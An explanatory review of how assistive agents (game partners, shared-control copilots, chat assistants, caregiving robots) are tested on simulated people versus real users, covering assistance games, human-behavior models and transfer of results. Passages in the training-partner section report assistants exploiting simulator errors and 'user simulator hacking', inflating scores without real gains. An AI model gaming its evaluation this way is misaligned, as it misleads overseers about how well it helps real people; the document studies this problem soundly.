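# Simulated people and real users as tests of assistive agents

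## What it means to test an assistant on a simulated person

An assistive agent is a program or robot that acts to help a person reach a goal, which it may have to infer. Examples include game partners, shared-control robot arms, typing aids and chat assistants. The direct way to find out whether such an agent helps is to test it with people, but this is slow and costs money. Most developers therefore test on a simulated human, a program that stands in for the person.

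In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The builder sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant has only the blocks already in place and the builder's actions to go on. The building site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Training the assistant takes far more games than any volunteer would play, so for most of the work the builder is also a program. It receives the blueprint, as a person would, and chooses one action at a time, whether walking, placing a block or breaking one. With this simulated builder, Laidlaw and colleagues could run a single test over 1,000 games. Their trial with real people had 16 participants, who also needed fewer actions with the assistant than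 without it.

### The assistance game

Researchers usually model such a situation as an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined for a "human" and a "robot" in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The two act in the same world and share one reward, a number they receive at each step of the game. In the Minecraft version, a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The reward depends on a goal parameter, $\theta$, which only the person observes. In Minecraft, $\theta$ is the blueprint. For a coding assistant, it could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass.

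A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The person's policy, $H$, takes in the state of the world and $\theta$. The assistant's policy, $R$, takes in the state and everything both players have done so far, but not $\theta$. Together they produce a joint return:

$$J(H,R)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\,\big]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward at the first step, $r_2$ the reward at the second, and so on to the last step, $T$. Each reward depends on the state of the world, $s$, the person's action, $a^{H}$, the assistant's action and the goal. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over goals, starting states and the randomness in both policies. $J(H,R)$ is therefore the expected total discounted reward when person $H$ works with assistant $R$. For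 a fixed $H$, the best response is the assistant that maximizes $J(H,R)$.

A computer can supply everything in this formula except $H$. Simulation replaces $H$ with a model, $\hat H$, and the tester measures $J(\hat H,R)$ in the hope of learning about $J(H,R)$. (Strictly, $H$ is a whole population of people who differ from one another, which makes the substitution harder.)

Replacing a real person with a simulated one is riskier in cooperation than in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the competitive one, the AI plans for the opponent's best move and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the AI expects the human to choose the branch worth 8, and the human's mistake leaves both of them with 1. A wrong model of an opponent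 can be harmless or even helpful because planning for the opponent's best move guarantees a minimum score, but an assistant that relies on its partner's best move has no such guarantee.

### Training partner, test partner, judge

A simulated human can do three jobs. As a training partner, it plays the person while a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant. As a test partner, it plays with a finished assistant to produce a score. As a judge, it rates the assistant. The Minecraft game needs no judge because each block can be checked against the blueprint, but someone has to decide whether a chat assistant's help was good.

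*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the interactor, which generates the user's turns, from the judge, which evaluates the result. The partner an assistant talks to is an interactor in both training and testing. The judge can be a separate program. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), for example, a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 10 on the criteria that human users apply.

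A simulated user that is good for training an assistant may be bad for testing it. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) argue that a simulator used for training should behave like real users, while one used for testing should predict how well the assistant will do with them. When they ranked simulators by each standard, the two rankings correlated negatively in six of ten comparisons. But they reconstructed their reference users from dialogue records and assigned success or failure by formula, so the result shows little more than that the two standards can rank simulators differently.

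In *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026), how closely a simulated searcher resembled real users was a poor guide to how well it tested search engines. The paper compared four simulators on one collection of real search sessions. The simulator that a classifier could most easily tell from real users came closest to the trusted ranking of ten search systems, with a rank correlation of 0.956 (1 is perfect agreement). The most lifelike simulator reached 0.778. The trusted ranking came from relevance judgments on documents, not from live users, and the ten systems were artificial.

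Developers often give the first two jobs to the same program: they train an assistant with $\hat H$ and then report its score with $\hat H$. Of all the scores available, this one carries the least information about people. To see why, write the simulated score as the true one plus an error that depends on the assistant:

$$J(\hat H,R)=J(H,R)+e(R)$$

Training searches for the $R$ with the largest left-hand side and cannot distinguish a gain in $J(H,R)$ from a gain in $e(R)$. It therefore tends to produce an assistant whose performance the simulator overestimates, and a test on the same simulator includes the same overestimate. A different simulator has errors too, but training could have exploited only those that the two simulators share.

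An assistant's score can depend heavily on which simulated user it is tested with. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a chat assistant with a language model that role-played the user. Training raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With a second simulator, fine-tuned on real users' messages, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while an assistant trained with the second simulator scored 82.5. Real people choosing between the first assistant's replies and those of the untrained assistant preferred the first assistant's 50.6% of the time, about what chance would produce.

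Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, trained a restaurant-booking system on a simulator that spoke in hand-written templates. The system succeeded in 97.5% of dialogues with that simulator, but in 54% with one that followed the same agenda and took its sentences from recorded conversations. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this problem "user simulator hacking". An agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user earned higher rewards in training than one trained with a more varied user, but did worse when a different model played the user.

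This home advantage is common but not universal. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), two customer-service agents each did better with the simulator they had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, after four passes through the training tasks. The pattern had disappeared after eight passes. The experiment had only one training run per agent and 34 test tasks, so it is weak evidence either way.

One partial remedy is to test the assistant on a simulated person it did not train with. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings of human play into two sets and trained a model on each. They used one model as the assistant's training partner and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing. The two models still come from the same kind of data and the same method, however, and Carroll and colleagues expect the training partner to resemble the proxy more than it resembles a person.

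### Level, ranking and sign

Whether simulated results "transfer" to people can mean three different things.

Level transfers if the simulated score is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the real one, so that $|J(\hat H,R)-J(H,R)|\le\varepsilon$, where the tester chooses $\varepsilon$. Ranking transfers if the assistant that does better with people also does better in simulation. Bernard and Balog state both conditions for conversational systems and credit the second to earlier work by Zhang and Balog. Sign transfers if the results in simulation and with people match on whether the assistant helps at all, compared with the person working alone. Sign is a ranking in which one of the competitors is "no assistant", but it is worth naming separately because making people worse off is a different sort of failure from being second best.

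Suppose a tester measures the percentage of a house finished in ten minutes. All the numbers in the next two tables are invented.

| | Simulated builder | Real builders |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70 | 50 |
| Assistant A | 80 | 54 |
| Assistant B | 90 | 61 |

Level fails badly here. The simulated scores are 20 to 29 points too high, and the benefit of assistant B comes out as 20 points when it is really 11. But B beats A and both beat no assistant in either column, so a developer who only wanted to know which assistant to release would have chosen correctly. Now a second simulator, with a third assistant:

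| | Simulated builder | Real builders |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 | 50 |
| Assistant A | 58 | 61 |
| Assistant B | 62 | 57 |
| Assistant C | 53 | 47 |

This simulator's scores are much closer to the real ones than the other simulator's, with none off by more than 6 points. But it still wrongly ranks B above A, and it shows C helping slightly when C actually hinders people. Both errors are reversals, meaning that the results from simulation and from real people differ on which assistant is better or on whether an assistant helps.

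A simple bound relates the two tables. If every simulated score is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one, then any two assistants whose real scores differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ must rank in the same order in simulation. With $\varepsilon=6$, this guarantees the order only for gaps above 12 points, and A and C are the only pair in the second table that far apart. Accurate simulated scores therefore guarantee the ranking only of assistants that differ widely, while developers most often need to compare close ones.

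The kind of transfer needed from simulated to real users depends on the decision. To choose between two versions of a product, it is enough for the simulator to rank them as real users would. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, treat help in comparing systems as a major criterion for a simulator meant for evaluation. A claim that an assistant saves its users a fifth of their effort requires the simulated measurements to match the real values. Neither is guaranteed. In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) compared simulators against real users' satisfaction with nine recommender systems. The language-model simulator was more reliable than the rule-based one but still had trouble reproducing real users' ranking of the systems.

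Simulated and real users can rank systems in opposite orders in real experiments as well as in invented examples. Shi and colleagues trained six restaurant systems, each with a different simulator. The system trained with template sentences succeeded in 98.3% of dialogues with its own simulator, and the one trained with recorded sentences succeeded in 92.5% with its own. But when 100 crowd workers talked to each system and said whether it had solved their problem, the template system scored 0.814 and the recorded-sentence system 0.906, where 1 means that every user's problem was solved. The margin of error on that gap is about 0.08, so the reversal is probably real, though it is one of fifteen possible pairs. Averaging each system's success over all six simulators would have put the recorded-sentence system ahead, 0.935 to 0.820.

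### The kinds of simulated human, and what they do to a comparison

A scripted human follows hand-written rules. A reward-maximizing human model knows the goal and picks actions according to how well they serve it, usually with some randomness. Behavior cloning trains a model on recorded play to predict what a person did in each situation. Hybrids add planning toward the goal to a cloned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose a hybrid for their simulated Minecraft builder. A language-model user is a language model prompted or trained to play the person talking to an assistant.

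The choice among them weighs most heavily on comparisons between assistants that infer goals and assistants that follow commands. An assistant that infers goals has a model of the person inside it. In the version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses, the robot holds a probability for each candidate goal, such as each shape the person might be building, and updates it after every human action by Bayes' rule:

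$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\;\propto\;P(a^{H}\mid s,\theta)\;b_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

The middle term, the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ would act this way, is a human policy. If it is wrong, the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from a sensible action.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects people to act as if alone, and starts with no leaning either way, would take the two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. A person who understood the robot would therefore make one of each, giving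 up 0.02 so that the robot would make 50 of each.

So the same robot earns different scores depending on whether $\hat H$ acts alone or teaches, and only studies of real people can show which of the two people do. An assistant that follows the order "fifty of each" doesn't need to assume either. If the tester's $\hat H$ matches the goal-inferring assistant's model of its user, that assistant interprets every action correctly, an advantage it may lose with real users. A simulated user can also put the goal-inferring assistant at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues found that language-model users tend to give complete information at the start of a conversation, which leaves little for an assistant to infer.

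## Scripted and reward-maximizing models of people

The simplest simulated human follows hand-written rules, like the restaurant customer that spoke in templates. In robotics, the rules usually describe a handicap. For *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine wrote several scripted pilots for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The assistive agent, or copilot, can't see the flags, so it has to work out the landing site from the pilot's key presses. It can replace a bad key press with a better one.

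Two of these pilots, the laggy and the noisy, are degraded versions of a trained controller that knows the landing site and lands in 72% of games. The laggy pilot imitates slow reactions by repeating its previous action with probability 0.85 at every step. At 50 steps per second, each choice lasts about 0.13 seconds on average. The noisy pilot picks a random action on 30% of steps, like someone who keeps hitting the wrong key. The sensor pilot follows a script that fires the side thruster toward the landing site, without accounting for gravity or using the main engine. It represents a person who shows where to land but doesn't try to fly. With the copilot's help, crash rates fell from 75% to 19% for the laggy pilot, from 70% to 16% for the noisy pilot, and from 100% to 65% for the sensor pilot.

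The noisy pilot is equally likely to make a mistake whether the result would be fatal or harmless. Real people tend to be more careful when more is at stake, and the most common reward-maximizing model includes this tendency.

### The Boltzmann model

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a;\theta)\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward a person with goal $\theta$ can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose there are two actions, worth 1.0 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 2. Their weights are $e^{2}=7.39$ and $e^{1}=2.72$, so the simulated person takes the better action 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. If the worse action were worth 2 points less than the better one, instead of half a point less, the person would choose it less than 2% of the time.

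The number $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero, the choices are random, and as it grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best action. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward makes the person more consistent at the same $\beta$, so a value that suits one task can't simply be copied to another.

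To fit $\beta$, a researcher takes people's recorded choices in a task with a known reward and finds the value that makes those choices most probable. If people took the better action in 73 of 100 choices like the one above, then $0.5\,\beta=\ln(73/27)$, which gives a $\beta$ of about 2. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that fitted $\beta$ this way, along with people's mistaken beliefs about the effects of their actions. Researchers often don't fit $\beta$ at all. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who train language models on human preferences typically set it to a constant, which treats every judgment as equally reliable.

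Some variants let $\beta$ vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes it a function of the situation, so that the same person can be more careful in some situations than in others. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each judgment. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias produced the judgment, and the higher the estimate, the lower the $\beta$. Models trained this way preferred biased answers less often, even when three quarters of the training labels were biased. But the researchers constructed those labels themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real annotators.

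Lowering $\beta$ makes a simulated person more random. It can't produce one who makes the same mistake every time.

### Mistakes that repeat

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day, as confidently as it did for the first, because it treats the four days as unrelated slips. If each slip has a 27% chance, as in the example above, four in a row would happen only about once in 190 tries, so a habit is a much better explanation.

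The difference is serious for an assistant that infers goals. Suppose it is considering two goals, one that favors action A and one that favors action B, each by the same half point. Each time the person chooses A, the odds of the A goal are multiplied by 73/27, or about 2.7. After four such choices, the odds are 55 to 1. If the person wanted B all along and chose A out of habit, the assistant is now nearly certain of the wrong goal. A simulated person with independent slips would seldom make it so confident in the wrong goal, because such slips tend to cancel out over many choices. Testing on that simulated person will therefore make patient observation look safer than it is.

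Laidlaw and Dragan's response is to assign probabilities to whole policies instead of single actions:

$$p(\pi)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that someone following policy $\pi$ can expect. Each simulated person gets one policy and keeps it, so early actions help predict later ones. There are far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that takes in the situation together with a random vector, and each value of the vector gives a different simulated person. In a small world where the player carries apples around an obstacle, one number in the vector controls which way the person goes on the way out, and another controls the way back. None of this requires human data if the reward is known.

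Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model's predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooking game for two. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. Laidlaw and colleagues later found that reward-maximizing models also predicted Minecraft players poorly. In Overcooked, the policy version came close to a behavior-cloned model trained on other people's games, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. Assistants trained with it also did better than Boltzmann-trained assistants when paired with a human proxy, though this is weaker evidence than a trial with people. Assistants that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, even though the model is meant to capture people's consistency over time. Laidlaw and Dragan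 suspect that the assistants with memory were hard to train.

Another approach is to model the cause of the mistakes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behavior to imperfect memory and estimates how limited a person's memory is from what they do. It assumes that the person knows exactly how the environment works, and its memory model is probably too simple for real people, as the paper acknowledges.

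### People who teach and people who just act

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call the person making staples and paperclips literal if they act as if alone, and pedagogic if they choose actions that would inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, while a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that whenever the person and the robot share one payoff, the four possible teams rank in this order, from best to worst, though neighbors can tie:

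1. a teacher with the pedagogic robot
2. a teacher with the literal robot
3. a literal person with the literal robot
4. a literal person with the pedagogic robot

The proof compares each team with the next. The pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is by definition the best response to a teacher. A teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does, and the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. In theory, then, the pedagogic robot and a teacher rank first among the teams, while the same robot and a literal person rank last.

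Milli and Dragan checked this against demonstrations from 60 people, which Ho and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. Each participant crossed a grid of colored tiles to reach a goal. Each of the three colors was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for its own points. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would see their route, and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. The robots had to infer from each route which colors were dangerous.

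When simulated teachers provided the routes, the pedagogic robot guessed more accurately than the literal one, as the theory predicts. With real people, the literal robot was slightly more accurate, even for the group that was trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so it shows only that the pedagogic robot's advantage in simulation did not appear with real people. The simulated teachers were a fair comparison, since their parameters were the ones that had best matched these same demonstrations. The pedagogic robot did worst of all with people who weren't trying to teach, which the theory also predicts.

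Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people who try to teach do so only some of the time. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the teaching group. When they simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

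Giving the pedagogic robot a model of this mixture made it no more accurate, although the mixture predicted people's actions much better. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that predicting behavior better can even make inference worse. Suppose only people with goal 2 take a certain action. A model that gets the frequency of that action wrong predicts poorly, but this error doesn't make it worse at inferring goals, because the action identifies goal 2 however often it occurs. Inference depends on how well the model handles the ambiguous actions.

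*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends the pedagogic robot. In its block-building game, the person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, while a literal person who wants the tall shape places one there half the time. A block at the side can therefore at most double the odds of the wide shape. If the literal robot initially gave the wide shape a probability below one third, it will build the tall one, and the person has no move that prevents this. The pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed the block on top, so it correctly infers the wide shape.

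This is a defect of literal inference, but the remedy depends on people following the convention. A literal person who wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side will get the wide one. The paper supports its argument with proofs and computed examples, while Milli and Dragan's evidence comes from people.

### How much a wrong model matters

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how badly goal inference fails when the assistant has the wrong idea of a person's biases. They began with the Bellman update, the formula with which a perfect planner works out the value $V$ of each situation:

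$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Altering each part produces a different bias. A smaller $\gamma$ models a short-sighted person. Distorting the probabilities $P$ models someone who overestimates their control over chance events, and distorting the reward $r$ models someone who fears losses more than they value gains. Softening the maximum produces the Boltzmann model.

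When the simulated person had one of these other biases and the robot assumed Boltzmann noise, the robot could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the person. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because the large one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. The robot concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In many cases, the robot could avoid such errors by assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength.

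A person's bias can help a robot learn their preferences if the robot models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so watching them revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their preferences, and watching them removed about half of the robot's uncertainty.

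Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, sound more optimistic. They first prove a discouraging result: when actions are continuous, a person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a huge error in the inferred goal. But such a person would have to behave oddly at exactly the actions that happened to be recorded. For better-behaved people, they prove that

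$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred goal. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real choices, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant $c$ comes from assuming log-concavity, which roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as the goal shifts in one direction won't become attractive again as it shifts further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this assumption is false.

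They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They used a behavior-cloned model of these players as the "true" human. The robot's estimate of the landing site improved steadily as its model of the human moved from a near-perfect pilot toward the clone.

The two papers are compatible. Boltzmann noise is very different from short-sightedness, so $D$ is large and the bound permits a large error. Hong and colleagues overstate their result when they say that, under their assumptions, a better human model will always improve the inferred goal. The bound limits the error, but the error can still rise within that limit even when the model improves, as Milli and Dragan's example suggests.

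Later work assumes that models of behavior are imperfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which the common models tolerate an error, and argues that nobody will eliminate such errors except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes training a program to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a model of that behavior, using tasks whose rewards are known.

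### The case for simple simulated people

Chan and colleagues explain that they used crude models of people because, in simulation, the experimenter chooses both the person's bias and the person's goal. An experimenter can't recruit someone who is short-sighted but otherwise perfectly rational, because real people have a mixture of biases. The experimenter also can't be sure what a real participant wants, and so can't be sure whether the robot's guess is right.

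Isolating one limitation at a time also shows what kind of help each one needs. Reddy and colleagues could adjust how readily their copilot overrode the pilot. The sensor pilot did best when the copilot allowed only the action it rated highest, while the laggy and noisy pilots did best with a setting about halfway along the scale. In a separate experiment, the sensor pilot landed in 46% of games with a copilot trained with it, but in at most 10% with copilots trained with other pilots or without one. A group of real players would have mixed these needs. Simulated pilots also don't lose patience, and a developer can reuse exactly the same ones to test the next version.

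A simple rule is also easy to check against people, and to replace if it is wrong. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) did this for robots that learn from a human supervisor who takes over when something goes wrong. A common rule has the simulated supervisor step in whenever the robot's current action is much worse than the best one available. This rule didn't fit the eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm through 24 training runs. The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. People stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress.

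The replacement rule is hardly more complicated. The supervisor takes over with one probability if the robot's progress over the last $k$ steps, $V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})$, is below a threshold, and with another probability otherwise. Here $V(s_t)$ is the value of the robot's situation at step $t$. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by their final success with this simulated supervisor, and the ranking exactly matched the one from real users. The old rule and random takeovers at the human rate both agreed less well with the real ranking. A random ordering of six algorithms would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the researchers had tuned $k$ and the threshold on human data, and they have not yet shown that the same rule predicts rankings for other kinds of robot.

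## Shared control and household robots: simulated operators and real ones

In shared control, a person steers a machine and a program adjusts the commands before the machine carries them out. The program is not told where the person wants to go. Reddy and colleagues' copilot for Lunar Lander works this way. Later studies reused its simulated pilots, so it is a convenient starting point for comparing simulated operators with real ones.

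### From simulated pilots to players

At every step, the copilot estimates the value $Q$ of six possible actions: steering left, right or not at all, with the main engine on or off. The pilot's current key press is one of the inputs to this estimate. The copilot then subtracts the value of the worst action from all six, which gives $Q'$, and permits only the actions for which

$$Q'(a)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,Q'(a^{*})$$

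where $a^{*}$ is the best action. Among the permitted actions, it takes the one that shares the most settings with the pilot's choice. Suppose three actions are worth −10, 2 and 6. After the subtraction they are worth 0, 12 and 16. With $\alpha=0.5$ the threshold is 8, so the copilot lets the pilot take the second action and overrules only the first. With $\alpha=0.2$ the threshold is 12.8, and only the best action is left.

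On its own, this copilot landed at the right site in 2.6% of games. Together with the laggy pilot it succeeded in 29%, compared with 15% for the pilot alone. The noisy pilot's success rate rose from 15% to 24%, and the sensor pilot's from 0% to 6%. These gains are much smaller than the drop in crashes, because many of the flights that no longer crashed still didn't end at the landing site.

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people. Each played 20 practice games, then 30 games alone and 30 with a copilot. The order of these two conditions varied between participants so that practice wouldn't favor either one. All 12 landed significantly more often with the copilot and crashed significantly less. Their main complaints were that the copilot behaved inconsistently and slowed the descent too much.

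But the people played an easier version of the game. Reddy and colleagues made the lander's legs more resistant to impact because participants found the original too hard. They also fine-tuned the copilot on each participant's own play, and gave it full control whenever the participant wasn't pressing a key. The simulated and human results therefore differ in the pilot, the game and the copilot, so the sizes of the gains can't be usefully compared. Tougher legs could reduce the copilot's benefit, because people crash less without it, or increase it, because more of the copilot's near misses count as landings. Still, the copilot helped in both cases. The simulated pilots, though meant to be clumsy, could sometimes land the original craft, which real people found too hard to fly.

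A second trial used a real drone. The pilot had to land on a pad with the camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot wanted to see. It had trained in a simulation that treated the drone as a single point and assumed no wind and perfect sensors. The four participants still landed correctly far more often with the copilot than without it. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants, but the experiment did test the copilot with physics and pilots that differed from those in its training.

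### Two later copilots

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, built a copilot that adds a correction, $a^{R}$, to the pilot's command, $a^{H}$. Training keeps the correction as small as possible on average while holding a general safety score, $J_{\text{safe}}$, above a threshold $d$:

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a^{R}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{safe}}>d$$

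The safety score penalizes crashing and flying out of bounds, and rewards slow, level flight. It does not depend on the user's goal, so the same copilot can assist someone who wants to land and someone who wants to reach a point in the air.

Schaff and Walter trained one copilot with a laggy pilot, one with a noisy pilot and one with behavior-cloned pilots that imitated individual novices. There were nine cloned pilots for Lunar Lander and 14 for a simulated drone. On their own, the clones landed in 0.3% of games and crashed in 99.6%. The copilot trained with them cut their crash rate to 1.5%, but their landing rate stayed at 0.3%.

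Sixteen people then played Lunar Lander with that copilot and with a placebo that changed nothing, without knowing which was which. With the real copilot they landed about 90% of the time. Judged by how often the pilots cloned from human data landed, the copilot would have looked useless. Their crash rate was a better guide. A clone that stays in the air still lacks the skill to land, but a person probably uses the extra time to aim.

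In Lunar Lander, the copilot trained with the noisy pilot had the highest success rate with all three kinds of simulated pilot. Schaff and Walter didn't test it with people, so their study can't show whether simulation ranked the copilots correctly.

Drone pilots were harder to help. In simulation, the copilot trained with clones raised the noisy pilot's success rate from 77% to 87%, but the laggy pilot's only from 68% to 69%. Another copilot, trained with a laggy pilot, kept the drone so stable that it rarely went anywhere, and the laggy pilot's success rate fell to 6%. People had a milder form of the same problem. Of 16 participants who flew the simulated drone with the clone-trained copilot, 11 significantly reduced their crash rate, but only 7 significantly improved their success rate. Many said the copilot overrode them to steady the drone, and more flights ran out of time. The other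 nine may still have benefited, because with 20 flights in each condition, a participant would have to go from about 10 successes to 16 for the improvement to count as significant.

In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), Yoneda, Sun and colleagues trained a copilot without a simulated human. The copilot is a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images by removing noise step by step. It learns what competent actions look like in each situation from records of an expert program's successful flights, with the goals deleted. When the pilot gives a command, the copilot adds random noise to it and then removes the noise, which pulls the command toward something an expert might do. A setting controls how much noise it adds, from 0, which leaves the command unchanged, to 1, which erases it completely.

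The laggy and noisy pilots were used only for testing here, so the copilot couldn't have learned to exploit them. They were still easier to help than people, because both were degraded versions of an expert like the one that supplied the training flights. Pulling their commands toward expert behavior therefore largely restored what they would have done without the lag or noise. Real pilots make other kinds of mistakes. The 17 participants played ten games with the copilot and ten without.

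These are the success rates from the three studies, in percent, without and with a copilot. The Schaff and Walter figures are for the copilot they gave to people.

| Study and task | Noisy pilot | Laggy pilot | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 15 → 24 | 15 → 29 | 30 to 80 with copilot, in an easier game |
| Schaff and Walter, Lunar Lander | 20 → 60 | 39 → 62 | about 90 with copilot |
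| Schaff and Walter, simulated drone | 77 → 87 | 68 → 69 | 7 of 16 significantly better |
| Yoneda and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 21 → 68 | 21 → 75 | 2 → 32 |
| Yoneda and colleagues, flying to a target | 14 → 45 | 31 → 55 | 17 → 35 |

In every case, copilots that helped the laggy and noisy simulated pilots also helped people, but the simulated and human results differed in size. Yoneda and colleagues' simulated pilots gained 47 and 54 percentage points in Lunar Lander, while people gained 31. In Schaff and Walter's version, people did far better with the copilot than any simulated pilot did. Because simulation overestimated the human result in one case and underestimated it in the other, a developer couldn't correct the error by discounting every simulated score by the same amount.

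Yoneda and colleagues also tested a simulated pilot that never touched the controls. With the copilot, it landed at the right site in 27% of games and crashed or flew out of bounds in 19%. Real people with the copilot landed at the right site in 32% of games and crashed in 61%. If both tests used the same noise setting, people's steering led to only slightly more correct landings than the copilot would have achieved by picking a site blindly, and to many more crashes. The human trial should have included a condition with nobody at the controls, as Reddy and colleagues' trial did.

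Yoneda and colleagues also had 14 people place a disk on one of two posts with a real robot arm. With the method's help, the success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and the average attempt took about a third fewer steps. The method can almost certainly help on real hardware, though the task was easy.

### When the simulated person has a body

The simulated people in the flying games only issue commands, but a robot that feeds or washes someone needs a simulated body to practice on, and that body can also be inaccurate. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) trained two robots, a PR2 and a wheelchair-mounted Jaco arm, to feed a person, give them a drink, scratch an itch on their arm and wash their arm in bed. Each robot practiced each task 50,000 times on a male and a female model of average size, both of which held still.

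Eight people then entered the same simulated rooms using virtual-reality headsets. They could see the robot approach and could move their heads, arms and upper bodies, but it couldn't hurt them. In simulation, the PR2 and the Jaco each had an average success rate of 46%. With people, the PR2 reached 50% and the Jaco 16%. The Jaco sometimes moved behind the wheelchair instead of toward the itch.

Erickson and colleagues had already noticed the problem in informal tests with members of their lab. The simulated people had one of two fixed torso heights and never bent at the waist. The researchers therefore varied the torso height over a range of 20 centimeters and tilted the waist by up to 10 degrees in any direction, then trained new control programs in the same way. The table gives the Jaco's success rates, in percent.

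| Task | Original, simulated people | Original, real people | Revised, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 75 | 63 | 45 |
| Drinking | 32 | 0 | 42 |
| Scratching | 48 | 0 | 62 |
| Bathing | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 46 | 16 | 37 |

The PR2 improved less, from 50% to 55%. Participants tended to deny that the original robots had helped them and to agree that the revised ones had.

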